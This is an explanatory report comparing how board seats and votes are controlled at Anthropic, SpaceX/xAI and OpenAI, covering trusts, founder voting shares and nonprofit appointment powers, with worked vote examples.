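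The balance was closer in October 2026, when the board had six directors and one empty seat. If all six attended a meeting, and the Trust's three voted one way and Razavi and the Amodeis the other, the motion would tie and fail. Each group could therefore block the other's motions but not pass its own. If the quorum is based on all seven seats, including the empty one, as is usual in Delaware, four directors would have to attend, so neither group could hold a valid meeting alone.

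(Directors don't have to vote in these groups, and usually won't. Hastings could side with Dario Amodei on a product release while Razavi voted against them both. The count matters in the rare case where the Trust's directors agree with each other and nobody else agrees with them.)

A tie leaves things as they are, which tends to help the executives. If the Trust's directors wanted to delay a model that the chief executive already had authority to release, their three votes would not be enough. But a tie can also block the executives, who would need the vote of at least one of the Trust's directors to get a merger or a new share issue through the board.

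Unfilled seats also weakened the Trust's protection against charter amendments. Under the 2024 charter, changing the Trust's powers required the approval of three-quarters of the board and a large stockholder vote. Until Hastings joined, the Trust had not chosen three of the four serving directors, so those three could meet the board requirement on their own.

Under Delaware's default rules, the Trust can fill a vacant seat quickly and without any other stockholder's support, but finding a suitable person who is willing to serve takes time. A vacancy is therefore most dangerous in a sudden dispute, when the Trust might need a fourth vote within days and have no candidate ready.

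### Why the majority took so long

Anthropic had promised that the Trust would have a board majority within four years of May 2023, and the Trust had one in less than three. But it filled its seats well after they became available. Its first director joined about eight months after the planned date, and its second about ten months after the July 2024 step. It gained its majority seventeen months after the Final Phase-In Date.

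AI Lab Watch asked in 2024 why the first election had taken so long and how the Trust had selected Kreps. The charter contained neither answer. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* argued more broadly that Anthropic had not publicly shown that the Trust could do anything its stockholders disliked. The delays are consistent with the suspicion that it could not, since a Trust reluctant to upset the company might well leave seats empty, but an independent Trust that was slow might do the same.

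Anthropic's reasons for the phase-in explain why the Trust's rights grew gradually, but not why the Trust took so long to use them. In later statements, the company described the Trust as a new body that had to be built and was choosing carefully. When Bahl and Robinson left in January 2026, Shah said they had helped to build the Trust "from the ground up", including the work of appointing Kreps and Hastings (Anthropic, 2026). When Anthropic announced the appointments of Hastings and Narasimhan, it explained why the Trust wanted each of them but not why the Trust hadn't filled the seats earlier.

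A shortage of trustees is one possible cause. The Trust had lost two of its five members by April 2024 and did not appoint another until Fontaine joined in June 2025. But three trustees were evidently enough to choose directors in early 2026, when the Trust elected Liddell and Narasimhan within about two months of each other, even though one of the three had joined only that January.

The allocation of seats on the old board may explain more. The 2024 charter left only two of the five seats to other stockholders, one for preferred stockholders and one for common stockholders. When Hastings joined in May 2025, Razavi held the preferred seat, which left one common seat for the two Amodeis. If that charter still applied, one of them must have held a seat that the Trust was entitled to fill.

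In that case, the Trust could have taken its third seat only by replacing the chief executive or the president on the board. The trustees might not have wanted to do that when they had no quarrel with either. The board later grew to seven seats, with two for the common stockholders and four for the Trust, so both Amodeis could stay while the Trust gained its majority.

This account fits the dates after May 2025, when the Trust added no director until the board grew and then added two quickly. It doesn't explain why the Trust waited until May 2025 to elect its second director, Hastings, when it could have filled the empty fifth seat from July 2024. The delay most likely had an ordinary cause, such as a slow search for candidates, but Anthropic has not explained it.

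### The board at the listing

When trading began on 19 November 2026, the Trust's one Class T share carried the right to elect four of the seven directors, according to The Tech Portal. The Trust therefore had the same number of seats as in April, but the listing changed who elects the other three.

Directors chosen by the Trust hold some of the board's most important positions. Hastings is the lead independent director. KSL reports that the board's safety and risk committee consisted of Liddell and Narasimhan in October, so the Trust had chosen both members. Daniela Amodei chairs the board.

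According to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, which describes the revised prospectus, Anthropic is a controlled company under Nasdaq's rules because of the Trust's power over the board, but it planned to use only one of the exemptions that come with this status. That exemption allows its nominating and corporate governance committee to include directors who are not independent. The audit and compensation committees consist entirely of independent directors, and most of the board is independent. If the Trust's fourth seat was still empty, that majority must have included Razavi, because the two Amodeis are executives and the Trust's three directors were only half of the six-member board.

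Anthropic has used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei, a co-founder, on the nominating committee, which on most boards recommends candidates for election. This is odd because the company qualifies for the exemption by having an outside trust elect most of its directors, yet the appointment gives a co-founder a larger part in choosing directors. The effect is probably greatest for the three seats outside the Trust's control. For the other four, the committee can suggest names, but the Trust holds the only share that votes.

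## Seats and votes kept by founders

Daniela Amodei sits on the nominating committee, which gives her a say in who stands for Anthropic's board. She and six other co-founders have a much bigger say in who wins the three seats that the Trust doesn't fill. Founders usually protect their position on a board by attaching a seat to a person or job, by keeping stock with extra votes, or by giving one director more than one vote. Anthropic's founders have an unusual kind of extra-vote stock, a single share whose votes increase whenever the company issues more voting stock.

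### A seat for a person or a job

A charter or voting agreement can reserve a seat for a named founder or for whoever holds a certain job. The difference matters most when a company dismisses a founder. At Larkfield, the invented developer with five seats, the stockholders have agreed to give the fifth seat to the chief executive, so a founder dismissed from that job would also lose the seat. If the agreement named the founder instead, the founder would stay on the board and vote on the new chief executive's plans.

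Either promise protects only one vote on the board, so founders who want to choose several directors need something stronger.

### Stock with extra votes

Supervoting stock has more than one vote per share, often ten. Suppose a company has 100 shares and its founder owns 10 of them, each with ten votes, while the other 90 have one vote each. The founder has 100 of the 190 votes, or about 53%, and can choose every director in a general election while owning a tenth of the company.

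The founder can lose that majority as the company raises money. If it sells another 100 one-vote shares, the founder will have 100 of 290 votes, or about 34%. This is a serious problem for the founders of an AI developer, which may need to sell stock many times to pay for computing power.

Founders have nonetheless become much more likely to keep extra votes when their companies go public. In 2025, 41% of US listings had more than one class of stock, compared with about 10% over the previous 45 years, according to figures Lichtenberg cites from Jay Ritter, a finance professor at the University of Florida. Among technology companies, 15 of that year's 31 listings did.

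Ritter also found that technology companies with several classes of stock beat comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over their first three years, while those with one class trailed by 2.4 points. This doesn't show that founder control improves results. Investors are more willing to accept weak voting rights in a company they expect to do well, so the better companies may have been more able to keep their founders in control.

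### A director with more than one vote

Supervoting stock helps a founder choose directors, but each director normally has one vote at a board meeting. Delaware law lets a company's charter give some directors more votes than others. The best-known reported case at an AI developer is that of Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, who founded Thinking Machines Lab and became its chief executive.

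Palazzolo and Mascarenhas reported in *Thinking Machines Lab CEO Has Unusual Control in Andreessen-Led Deal* that Murati's board vote would equal all the other directors' votes plus one. On a five-member board, the other four directors would have four votes and Murati would have five. If the company added two directors, she would have seven. She could therefore outvote the rest of the board even if investors filled every other seat.

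The evidence for this is thin. The report described the terms of a $2 billion investment, led by the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz, that had not yet closed. Fortune (2025) repeated the claim that week but credited the original report, so it isn't independent confirmation. A copy of Wikipedia's article *Thinking Machines Lab* states Murati's deciding vote as fact and adds that the founding shareholders have extra votes. The company's charter would be better evidence. If Thinking Machines is a Delaware corporation, its charter must provide for any extra votes Murati has as a director, and anyone can request a copy from the state, as AI Lab Watch did for Anthropic.

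If the report is right, the founders' extra stockholder votes also matter. A director with five board votes loses them all if stockholders remove her, so Murati needs protection from removal as well.

Anthropic had a milder version of this arrangement before its listing. Under the charter in force in early October 2026, the chief executive could break a tie on the board, according to loops. The board had six members that month, so Dario Amodei could have broken a three-to-three tie in his own side's favour, and the Trust's three directors could not have blocked the other three by themselves. Anthropic amended its charter again for the listing, and it's unclear whether the tie-breaking rule survived.

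### How the Class F share works

Anthropic asked its stockholders in September 2026 to approve special voting stock for the founders, according to The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO*. Anthropic issued the resulting Class F share to Founder LLC, a company the co-founders had organised to hold it.

The share carries 50.1% of the general vote, which elects every director outside the Trust's four seats. It gives its holder nothing else, neither a dividend nor a claim on the company's assets. Libnanews' second-hand account of the final prospectus matches the October filing on the main terms and adds some detail, though its finer points may be unreliable.

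The Class F share has no fixed number of votes. Anthropic calculates the number for each stockholder vote so that it always equals 50.1% of the total. The founders' holdings reported by Financial Express imply about 7.5 billion Class A shares after the offering, which would give the Class F share about 7.53 billion votes. If Anthropic issued another 2.5 billion Class A shares, the Class F share would have about 10.04 billion votes. New stock therefore can't dilute the founders' majority the way it would if that majority came from ordinary ten-vote shares.

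Founder LLC has seven members: Dario and Daniela Amodei, Jack Clark, Tom Brown, Christopher Olah, Jared Kaplan and Sam McCandlish. Each has one vote on how to use the share, and a majority normally decides. Any four of them can direct all of the share's votes, according to Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live*. Some decisions need more than a simple majority, according to Libnanews.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive, has only one of the seven votes. Four of his co-founders could use the share to vote him off the board, but he would remain chief executive unless the board also dismissed him. Elon Musk personally holds voting control at SpaceX, so he doesn't need the support of such a group.

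Ben Mann isn't a member, even though Anthropic has often called him a co-founder and he has worked there since it began in January 2021. According to a footnote in the October filing, he will have no part in deciding how the company votes its Class F share (Dina, 2026, *Ben Mann is missing from the seven founders who will control Anthropic*). Anthropic told the San Francisco Standard that it was still fair to call him a co-founder, so the title evidently carries no voting rights by itself.

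If no majority of the members agrees, the Class F share's votes split in the same way as those of the Class A holders, according to Lichtenberg and Libnanews. Libnanews reports that the final prospectus requires a quorum for this. A very low turnout might therefore prevent it.

### One election, with numbers

Suppose one of the three seats outside the Trust's control is up for election. For simplicity, assume the general vote has 1,000 votes. The Class F share carries 501 of them, and all the Class A shares together carry the other 499.

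The founders also own Class A stock, which they can vote separately. Financial Express reports that each founder's individual holding carries about 1.6% of the total voting power. Out of every 1,000 votes, that is about 16 each, or 112 for all seven, and everyone else has 387.

The candidates are Park and Quinn. Every outside stockholder votes for Quinn, and each founder votes for the same candidate inside Founder LLC as with their own stock.

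| What the founders do | Class F votes | Class A votes | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| All seven support Park | Park 501 | Park 112, Quinn 387 | Park wins, 613 to 387 |
| Four support Park, three support Quinn | Park 501 | Park 64, Quinn 435 | Park wins, 565 to 435 |
| Three support each candidate, one abstains | Park 50, Quinn 451 | Park 48, Quinn 435 | Quinn wins, 886 to 98 |

When the founders agree, outside stockholders can't win. They hold less than the 49.9% of votes that the Class A shares carry, because the founders own more than a fifth of those shares. Even if all 499 Class A votes, including the founders' own, went to Quinn, Park would still win by 501 to 499. Anthropic warns buyers in its filing that they generally can't affect the outcome "regardless of how they vote".

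A simple disagreement among the founders doesn't help the outsiders either. If four founders prefer Park and three prefer Quinn, Founder LLC still casts all 501 votes for Park, including the share belonging to the three.

The result changes only when neither candidate has the support of four founders. Quinn then has 435 of the 483 Class A votes cast, or about 90%, and receives about 90% of the Class F votes as well. One founder's abstention therefore turns a clear defeat for Quinn into a win by a wide margin. With seven founders and two candidates, a deadlock requires at least one abstention. A deadlock becomes more likely if one founder leaves, because the remaining six can split evenly.

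### How the founders' control could end

A founder can lose membership of Founder LLC by leaving Anthropic, dying, selling too many shares or being removed for "cause", according to *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*, a Reuters story in The Straits Times based on a September draft of the prospectus. These conditions don't clearly cover a founder whom the board dismisses without cause. In a serious dispute, the board might therefore dismiss a founder who then kept a vote on who sits on the board.

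The limit on selling shares is loose. According to Lichtenberg, founders can give away 98% of their stock and still keep their say over the Class F share. For a founder with 240 million shares, the remaining 2% would be 4.8 million shares, worth about $400 million at the offering price.

The founders' control starts to end once Founder LLC has had fewer than three eligible members for 90 consecutive days. According to Libnanews, a 450-day transition then begins, after which Anthropic takes back the Class F share without paying for it. The whole process would take at least 540 days. Dissolving Founder LLC can also end the arrangement.

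As members leave, fewer people are needed for a majority. Three would be enough if five members remained, and two if three remained, so two founders could in principle control 50.1% of the general vote for years.

Each founder can also name successors in order of preference, and Dina reports that these lists are confidential. In The Straits Times' account of the September draft, successors count towards the minimum of three, while Lichtenberg and Libnanews mention only founders. If successors do count, the Class F share could outlast all seven founders, and outside stockholders wouldn't know who was next in line to control it.

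After the share ends, the Class A holders would elect directors to all seats except the Trust's. According to KSL, directors would then serve staggered three-year terms. This would slow any attempt to replace them.

### The case for founder control

Anthropic's filing describes the seven founders as "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". The company argues that developing AI responsibly sometimes means giving up money, and that stockholders who disliked this could vote out directors or accept a takeover offer if the founders did not control the general vote. It warns that its decisions may conflict with investors' financial interests, even in the long term.

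It gives examples of such restraint. Anthropic limited access to Mythos Preview, a model with strong cybersecurity skills, and chose not to build image and video generators so that it could use its computing power for research and safety. These decisions are evidence of what the company's leaders were willing to give up. But the leaders made them before the Class F share existed, so the examples don't show that they needed the share. Anthropic could reasonably reply that it was private then, without public stockholders watching its share price every day.

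Having seven people decide instead of one gives some protection. A founder who wanted to abandon a safety commitment for profit would need to persuade three others before Founder LLC could vote for directors who agreed. But the seven have worked together since leaving OpenAI, and some have known each other for more than a decade, so they may well be less independent of each other than seven people chosen from outside.

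The founders have also pledged to give away 80% of their Anthropic stock, which weakens but doesn't remove their personal interest in the share price. At the offering price, 240 million shares are worth about $20 billion, so a founder who gave away 80% of them would still have about $4 billion.

### Control without ownership

The pledge also illustrates the main objection, that the founders' control doesn't depend on how much of the company they own. By Lichtenberg's figures, the founders' 1.68 billion shares are about 10% of Anthropic. After giving away 80% of their stock, they would own about 2%, but Founder LLC would still have 50.1% of the general vote. People with a small stake bear little of the loss if their decisions reduce the company's value.

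Founders can also keep the votes on shares they give away. Financial Express reported that Dario Amodei has irrevocable proxies to vote 4.6 million shares held by donor-advised funds, which are accounts for charitable giving.

According to UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights through Founder LLC*, the prospectus warns that the founders' interests may differ from those of other stockholders and that the structure could make it harder to remove directors or complete an unwanted merger. Investors who disagree can sell their shares, or sue if the directors breach their duties, but they can't vote the founders out of power.

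Stockholders sometimes want more safety, too. The Straits Times cites Meta, where Mark Zuckerberg has long had voting control. Activist stockholders spent years raising concerns about children's safety at its annual meetings, and the company resisted them. In August 2026, Meta agreed to pay up to $18 billion to resolve such concerns. Voting control would protect Anthropic's founders equally from investors who wanted more caution and those who wanted less.

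The Trust partly answers the objection, since it can fill a majority of the board without the founders' votes. But this also weakens the argument that the founders need the Class F share to protect the mission. Without the Class F share, Class A holders would elect three of the seven directors, and they couldn't take over the board while the Trust kept its own four seats filled. The share matters more for mergers and other questions that go directly to stockholders. It affects the board most when one of the Trust's seats is empty.

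## xAI and SpaceX: a board without a mission body

Elon Musk can elect all eight directors of SpaceX, the rocket and satellite company that bought his AI developer, xAI, in February 2026. No trust or nonprofit elects any of them. Anthropic's founders, by comparison, can elect only three of its seven directors. xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, began with a legal commitment to benefit society but dropped it after little more than a year.

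### xAI before SpaceX

Musk became chief executive and a director of xAI in March 2023, according to SpaceX's *S-1/A#2*, an amended prospectus dated 3 June 2026. xAI incorporated in Nevada as a for-profit benefit corporation, that state's version of a PBC, as Peterson reported in *Musk’s xAI Incorporates as Benefit Corporation With ‘Positive Impact’ Goal*. The Decoder gives its stated purpose as creating "a material positive impact on society and the environment, taken as a whole", which is not specific to AI.

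xAI's status as a public benefit corporation ended in May 2024, according to Nevada state records described in MediaPost's *xAI Quietly Rescinds 'Public Benefit Corp' In Nevada*, which relays CNBC's reporting. A year later, Fortune (2025) still listed xAI among the AI companies that had chosen the form. Musk's lawyer made the same mistake that month in court filings against OpenAI, according to a summary of CNBC's report on Dailymotion.

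xAI then went through two mergers, as the buyer in the first and the company bought in the second. The table sets out who could elect its directors at each stage.

| From | What happened | Who could elect xAI's directors |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | xAI starts as a Nevada benefit corporation | Its stockholders; the division of seats was not public |
| May 2024 | xAI drops its benefit status | The same |
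| 28 March 2025 | xAI acquires X, Musk's social media company | Stockholders of the combined company, which Musk controlled |
| 2 February 2026 | SpaceX acquires xAI | SpaceX, which Musk controlled |
| 12 June 2026 | SpaceX's shares begin trading | SpaceX, now with public stockholders whom Musk can outvote |

The evidence for Musk's control in 2025 is an accounting note in SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which treats both mergers as deals between entities "under common control". Accountants generally use that phrase when one holder has more than half of the votes in each company. By March 2025, therefore, Musk could very probably have won any general election of xAI's directors.

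The note doesn't settle whether xAI's investors had their own board seats, because preferred stockholders can elect a director separately, no matter who controls the general vote. xAI never disclosed which investors, if any, could name a director or an observer. Any such right would normally have ended when SpaceX bought the company.

### What the benefit purpose added

The benefit purpose gave xAI's directors more discretion, but The Decoder reported that under Nevada law it also required a yearly outside assessment of the company's compliance and a published report on its public impact. According to the Dailymotion summary, xAI never published the impact reports expected of such a company. That evidence is second-hand, but it's unsurprising that a company would neglect a report if nobody with power over it was asking for one.

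xAI's purpose didn't give anyone a vote, so only the directors and stockholders whom the commitment was meant to restrain could object to dropping the status. A mission body with one seat on the board would at least have had a director who heard about the plan. If the charter had also required the mission body's consent, it could have refused.

Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, the group that found the Nevada filings, accused xAI of using the status for publicity and then abandoning it. The records don't establish a motive. Without the status, xAI's directors could still spend money on safety if they thought it served the business, as directors of an ordinary company can. But dropping it ended a public commitment, and no outsider had a vote on whether to keep it.

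### SpaceX's two classes of voting stock

SpaceX announced a price of $135 a share in *Space Exploration Technologies Corp. Announces Pricing of Initial Public Offering* (2026). The public bought Class A stock, which carries one vote per share. Class B stock has ten votes per share, and SpaceX can issue more of it only to Musk, his family and certain related entities. A third class has no votes, and no shares of it were due to be outstanding after the listing.

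Ten votes per share is ordinary for supervoting stock. The charter also gives Class B holders a separate right to elect, on their own, 51% of the directors, rounded up to a whole number. On a board of eight, 51% is 4.08, so Class B holders elect five directors. Class A and Class B holders elect the other three together.

| Who elects them | Directors named in the June prospectus |
|---|---|
| Class B alone (5) | Elon Musk; Gwynne Shotwell, SpaceX's president; Antonio Gracias of Valor; Donald Harrison of Google; Luke Nosek of Gigafund |
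| Class A and Class B together (3) | Ira Ehrenpreis of DBL Partners; Randy Glein of DFJ Growth; Steve Jurvetson of Future Ventures |

After the offering, Musk was due to hold about 91.6% of the Class B stock and about 82% of all votes. That would let him fill five board seats through the Class B vote and the other three through the general vote.

(Other figures are in circulation. The prospectus also gives 84.4%, which counts shares Musk could obtain by exercising options. An investors' group put his vote at 88.4%, which doesn't match anything in the prospectus.)

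About a fifth of the votes come from shares that Musk hasn't earned yet but can already vote. SpaceX gave him one billion Class B shares that vest only if the company reaches a series of market values and establishes a colony of at least a million people on Mars. Another 302 million depend on market values and on data centres beyond Earth. Without the unearned shares he would still have about 78% of the votes, so they make little difference at present.

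On the prospectus's figures, Musk could sell every share he owns outright and still elect five of the eight directors, as long as he stayed employed and his unvested shares remained outstanding. Class B stock generally turns into Class A when its holder sells it, so selling would reduce his general vote. But his unvested shares alone would outnumber everyone else's Class B stock by more than two to one.

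Five of the eight directors run investment firms, but investors as a group elect none of them. SpaceX's preferred stock was due to convert into common stock at the listing, and the investors' rights agreement described in the prospectus covers the registration of shares for sale. Glein, a board observer since 2009, became a director only in February 2026. Like Razavi at Anthropic, these investors now depend on a founder's vote to stay on the board.

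Harrison's seat is also unusual, because he is a senior Google executive and SpaceX has owned a direct competitor to Google's AI models since it bought xAI. He joined the board in 2015, long before the purchase. The Clayton Act's ban on shared directors has exceptions for small overlaps in sales, so his position isn't necessarily unlawful.

### Who can dismiss Musk

Under SpaceX's charter, only the holders of a majority of the Class B stock can remove Musk as chief executive, chairman or director, so the board lacks the usual power to dismiss its chief executive. Fortune (2026) quotes a letter in which public fund overseers observe that, "as a mathematical matter", he can be fired only if he votes against himself.

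Lucian Bebchuk, a professor at Harvard Law School, called the provision "not common", according to the Miami Herald's *SpaceX filing grants Elon Musk unprecedented governance control*. SpaceX's seven other directors could not remove Musk even if they all agreed that he should go. This goes further than anything known about Anthropic's arrangement, under which the board can still dismiss Dario Amodei as chief executive.

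Musk, by contrast, can remove any of the other directors without giving a reason. The charter lets stockholders act by written consent, so he can remove a director and fill the seat by signing documents, without waiting for an annual meeting.

### What Texas law changes

SpaceX moved its incorporation from Delaware to Texas in February 2024. Musk could hold the same voting power under Delaware law, which also allows supervoting stock and board seats reserved for one class of stock. Texas law mainly affects what other stockholders can do if they object.

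SpaceX's bylaws require stockholders to hold at least 3% of its shares before they sue directors on the company's behalf, a threshold Texas law allows listed companies to set. SpaceX valued a 3% stake at about $53 billion at the offering price. By comparison, a stockholder in a listed Delaware public benefit corporation needs at most $2 million of stock to sue over how its directors balance profit against the public benefit.

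A SpaceX stockholder who meets the threshold must then prove that a director breached a duty through fraud, intentional misconduct, a knowing violation of the law or an act beyond the company's powers. That would be much harder than in the Trados case, where conflicted directors had to prove that their deal was fair. SpaceX stockholders' disputes must also generally go to the Texas Business Court or, if a court refuses to send them there, to arbitration. Stockholders give up jury trials and can't bring a class action unless SpaceX agrees.

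Proposing a vote is also hard. Anyone who wants to put a question about AI safety to SpaceX's stockholders must hold 3% of the voting shares for six months and ask for support from holders of at least 67% of the voting power. Stockholders other than Musk have about 18% of the voting power, so the proposer has to ask him too. The rule doesn't apply to board nominations, but Musk can vote those down.

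A federal court has upheld a similar 3% threshold for lawsuits at another Texas company. When SpaceX filed its prospectus, no court had decided on the rule about proposals, and SpaceX expected someone to challenge it eventually.

### Who had authority over Grok's images

In January 2026, xAI restricted Grok's image tools after people had used them to make sexualised pictures of real people without their consent. Musk was then xAI's president, treasurer and chief executive, as well as a director. He had the executive authority to order, reject or relax the restrictions, and because he controlled the vote, xAI's other directors probably could not have overruled him for long.

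SpaceX bought xAI within weeks. Formal authority over Grok moved to SpaceX's management and board, but Musk led both too. Under the prospectus, management is directly responsible for assessing risks and putting controls in place, while the board oversees the most significant risks. SpaceX planned two board committees for its listing, one for audit and one for pay and nominations. Anthropic's board, by contrast, has a separate committee for safety and risk.

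If five SpaceX directors wanted to keep a new image tool offline until engineers had tested it further, they could pass a resolution that Musk, as chief executive, would have to follow. But he could replace enough of them to reverse the decision, and they couldn't dismiss him if he ignored it. They could still try to persuade him, or resign and publicly explain why, which might carry some weight with regulators and customers.

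It's unclear how willing they would be to try. SpaceX classes five of its eight directors as independent under Nasdaq's rules, although a controlled company doesn't need an independent majority. But those rules are mainly about ties to the company, and several of the five have a history with Musk. Ehrenpreis sits on the board of Tesla, Musk's car company. Jurvetson sat on it for 11 years, and Nosek co-founded PayPal with Musk. Besides Musk, the other two directors are Shotwell, who works under him and whose salary he has historically set, and Gracias, who was a Tesla director for 14 years.

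### One person in charge

One argument for this arrangement is that Musk can act quickly. He doesn't need to negotiate with a trust or win over six co-founders before he withdraws a dangerous product, and investors can't force him to put it back on sale. He can also fund projects that may not pay off for many years.

A single decision-maker is also easier to hold responsible. At a company with trustees, founders and several kinds of director, each group can blame another when a model causes harm. At SpaceX, the public knows that Musk could have prevented it. He also has far more of his own money at stake than Anthropic's founders do. He owns about 36% of SpaceX, not counting unvested shares, so a disaster that destroyed the company's value would cost him a great deal.

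Institutional investors accept part of this argument. The Council of Institutional Investors' *Corporate Governance Provisions in the Proposed Initial Public Offering* (2026), a letter sent to SpaceX three days before trading began, acknowledged that founder-led companies "can and do create substantial value". But the council wanted each share to carry one vote. Failing that, it wanted the extra votes to end within seven years unless each class of stockholders agreed to extend them. SpaceX's structure had no such time limit.

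People can blame Musk, but nobody inside the company can remove him, and the Texas rules make it hard for stockholders to sue. These limits weaken the argument about responsibility. Musk's financial stake doesn't fully solve the problem, because someone whose picture Grok has altered may suffer serious harm without any noticeable effect on SpaceX's share price.

Speed has a similar drawback, because a founder who can withdraw a product in an afternoon can release one just as quickly. Musk's attention is also divided. SpaceX warns investors that he doesn't work for it full time, and its charter allows him to run competing businesses.

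The people around Musk may have their own reasons to favour rapid growth in AI. Companies within xAI have agreed to pay Valor, the investment firm that Gracias founded and runs, a total of about $20.2 billion under three leases for computing equipment. SpaceX planned for its audit committee to review such deals without the interested director taking part. The two members it had named to that committee, Glein and Jurvetson, both hold board seats that Musk's votes can fill.

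## How OpenAI's nonprofit appoints the company's board, and who sits on both

A nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, appoints the whole board of OpenAI Group, the public benefit corporation that makes ChatGPT. Unlike at SpaceX, neither the founders nor the investors can elect a director. But all nine of the company's directors also sit on the Foundation's eleven-member board, so they would have most of the votes if the Foundation had to decide whether to replace them.

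### The 2025 recapitalisation

OpenAI started in 2015 as a nonprofit. Its mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most work as well as people can, benefits all of humanity. OpenAI added a for-profit subsidiary in 2019 to raise money, and the nonprofit managed it directly. In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to separate the two. A new public benefit corporation would run the business, while the nonprofit would do charitable work in areas such as health care, education and science.

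That plan would have left the nonprofit with no more power than any other minority stockholder, according to the *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) from Not For Private Gain, a campaign against the restructuring. A former OpenAI employee wrote the statement with staff from two advocacy groups, one of which found xAI's filings in Nevada.

State attorneys general could intervene because they supervise charities. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, represents the beneficiaries of Delaware nonprofits, and in OpenAI's case those beneficiaries are all of humanity. She began a review in October 2024 and coordinated it with California's attorney general, Rob Bonta. In May 2025 OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would stay in control after all. The recapitalisation, which replaced the old ownership interests with stock in a new corporation, closed on 28 October 2025.

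Both attorneys general agreed not to object to the deal in return for commitments from OpenAI, but neither formally approved it. Jennings's conditions appear in the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). Bonta's are in a memorandum of understanding between OpenAI and the California Attorney General (2025), which the parties can end only by mutual agreement.

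### The stock that appoints the board

The Foundation's Class N common stock gives its board the sole power to appoint OpenAI Group's directors for as long as the Foundation holds the stock. The board can also remove them. (Anthropic also has Class N stock, but it carries almost no votes.) OpenAI's *Our structure* adds that the Foundation can replace directors at any time. It doesn't need other stockholders' support to do so.

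The Foundation holds several vetoes that protect its right to appoint directors. Under the California memorandum, OpenAI Group needs the Foundation's written approval to issue more Class N stock or to amend its charter in a way that particularly harms the Class N holder. It also needs approval to create most other kinds of stock that can vote on electing directors. Without these vetoes, the company could give another holder a competing right to fill seats.

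OpenAI Group needs the Foundation's approval to issue stock that votes on electing directors, except that it can issue Class B common stock to pay for an acquisition without that approval. This is puzzling, because the exception would be unnecessary if Class B stock had no vote on directors. Perhaps Class B holders would elect directors if the Foundation ever gave up its Class N stock, a decision the memorandum leaves to the Foundation's board.

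Investors who hold OpenAI's preferred stock can't elect a director, because the Foundation has the right to appoint the whole board. The charter authorises about 5.5 billion preferred shares in several series, according to *OpenAI Officially Forms Delaware Public Benefit Corporation*. Before Anthropic's listing, by contrast, holders of its voting preferred stock could elect a director.

### The Foundation's money and Microsoft's

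The Foundation also owns ordinary stock in the company. When the recapitalisation closed, it held a 26% stake in OpenAI Group, worth about $130 billion. Microsoft held slightly more, roughly 27%, but could not appoint any directors. Employees, former employees and other investors held the remaining 47%.

The Foundation also has a warrant that entitles it to more shares if OpenAI Group's share price is more than ten times higher after 15 years. The number of shares increases with the price, but OpenAI hasn't published how many are involved.

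OpenAI argues that this financial interest gives the Foundation more money for charity as the company becomes more valuable. Not For Private Gain warns that the warrant rewards speed when the public might be better off with caution. Anthropic avoided this problem by giving its Trust's stock no economic rights. OpenAI's directors wouldn't personally receive the Foundation's gains, so the temptation is weaker than for an ordinary investor. But they could still persuade themselves to take risks because the Foundation expects to spend the proceeds on curing diseases.

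### Whether anyone else can remove a director

Both attorneys general describe the Foundation's power to appoint directors as "sole", but neither uses that word for its power to remove them. The difference appears to be deliberate. Stockholders can also remove a director by a two-thirds vote, according to Not For Private Gain's reading of OpenAI Group's charter. Stockholders other than the Foundation can't remove more than a third of the board in any twelve months.

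If each share has one vote and the Foundation opposes a removal, the other stockholders have 74% of the votes on the October 2025 figures and need about 67%. That is roughly 90% of their own votes, so Microsoft, or any group of other holders with 7.5% of the stock, could block the removal by siding with the Foundation.

With nine directors on the board, stockholders could remove at most three in a year. The Foundation would then choose the replacements, and it could pick three people with much the same views. Stockholders can therefore punish a director they think is too willing to sacrifice profit, but they can't install their own candidate. The threat of removal might still influence a director who wants to keep the job.

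### The two boards

The table combines OpenAI's list from June 2026 with the Foundation's announcements that July and September.

| Director | Background | OpenAI Foundation | OpenAI Group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bret Taylor | Technology executive | Chair | Chair |
| Sam Altman | Chief executive of OpenAI | Director | Director |
| Adam D'Angelo | Co-founder of Quora, a question-and-answer site | Director | Director |
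| Sue Desmond-Hellmann | Former head of the Gates Foundation | Director | Director |
| Paul Nakasone | Retired US Army general | Director | Director |
| Adebayo Ogunlesi | Infrastructure investor | Director | Director |
| Nicole Seligman | Lawyer and former Sony executive | Director | Director |
| David Vélez | Founder of Nubank, a digital bank | Director | Director |
| Robin Vince | Chief executive of BNY, a financial services company | Director | Director |
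| Zico Kolter | Computer scientist | Director | Non-voting observer |
| Paul Christiano | AI safety researcher | Director | Non-voting observer |

Nine people therefore sit on both boards, which makes them interlocking directors. They are the company's entire board and nine of the Foundation's eleven directors. The Clayton Act's ban on shared directors is not at issue, because the Foundation controls the company and doesn't compete with it.

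The membership has changed several times since the recapitalisation. Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, resigned in November 2025 after lawmakers released his correspondence with Jeffrey Epstein (Bloomberg Government, *Larry Summers Steps Down From OpenAI Board Over Epstein Ties*, 2025). In July 2026 the OpenAI Foundation announced that Vélez and Vince would join both boards.

Christiano joined the OpenAI Foundation's board in September. Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) reported that he would be a director of both organisations, but according to the Foundation's announcement he is only an observer at the company. He led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and was a trustee of Anthropic's Trust until April 2024, so he has served on both companies' mission bodies.

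### How the overlap affects a vote

If OpenAI Group's board voted five to four for a plan that the four considered a betrayal of the mission, the formal remedy would be for the Foundation to remove the five and appoint others. The Foundation's board, made up of the same nine people plus Kolter and Christiano, would make that decision. Removal would need six votes if all eleven attended and a simple majority decided.

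| Company directors who want the removal | Foundation-only directors who agree | Votes on the Foundation's board | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 9 | 2 | 2 of 11 | Fails |
| 3 of 9 | 2 | 5 of 11 | Fails |
| 4 of 9 | 1 | 5 of 11 | Fails |
| 4 of 9 | 2 | 6 of 11 | Passes |

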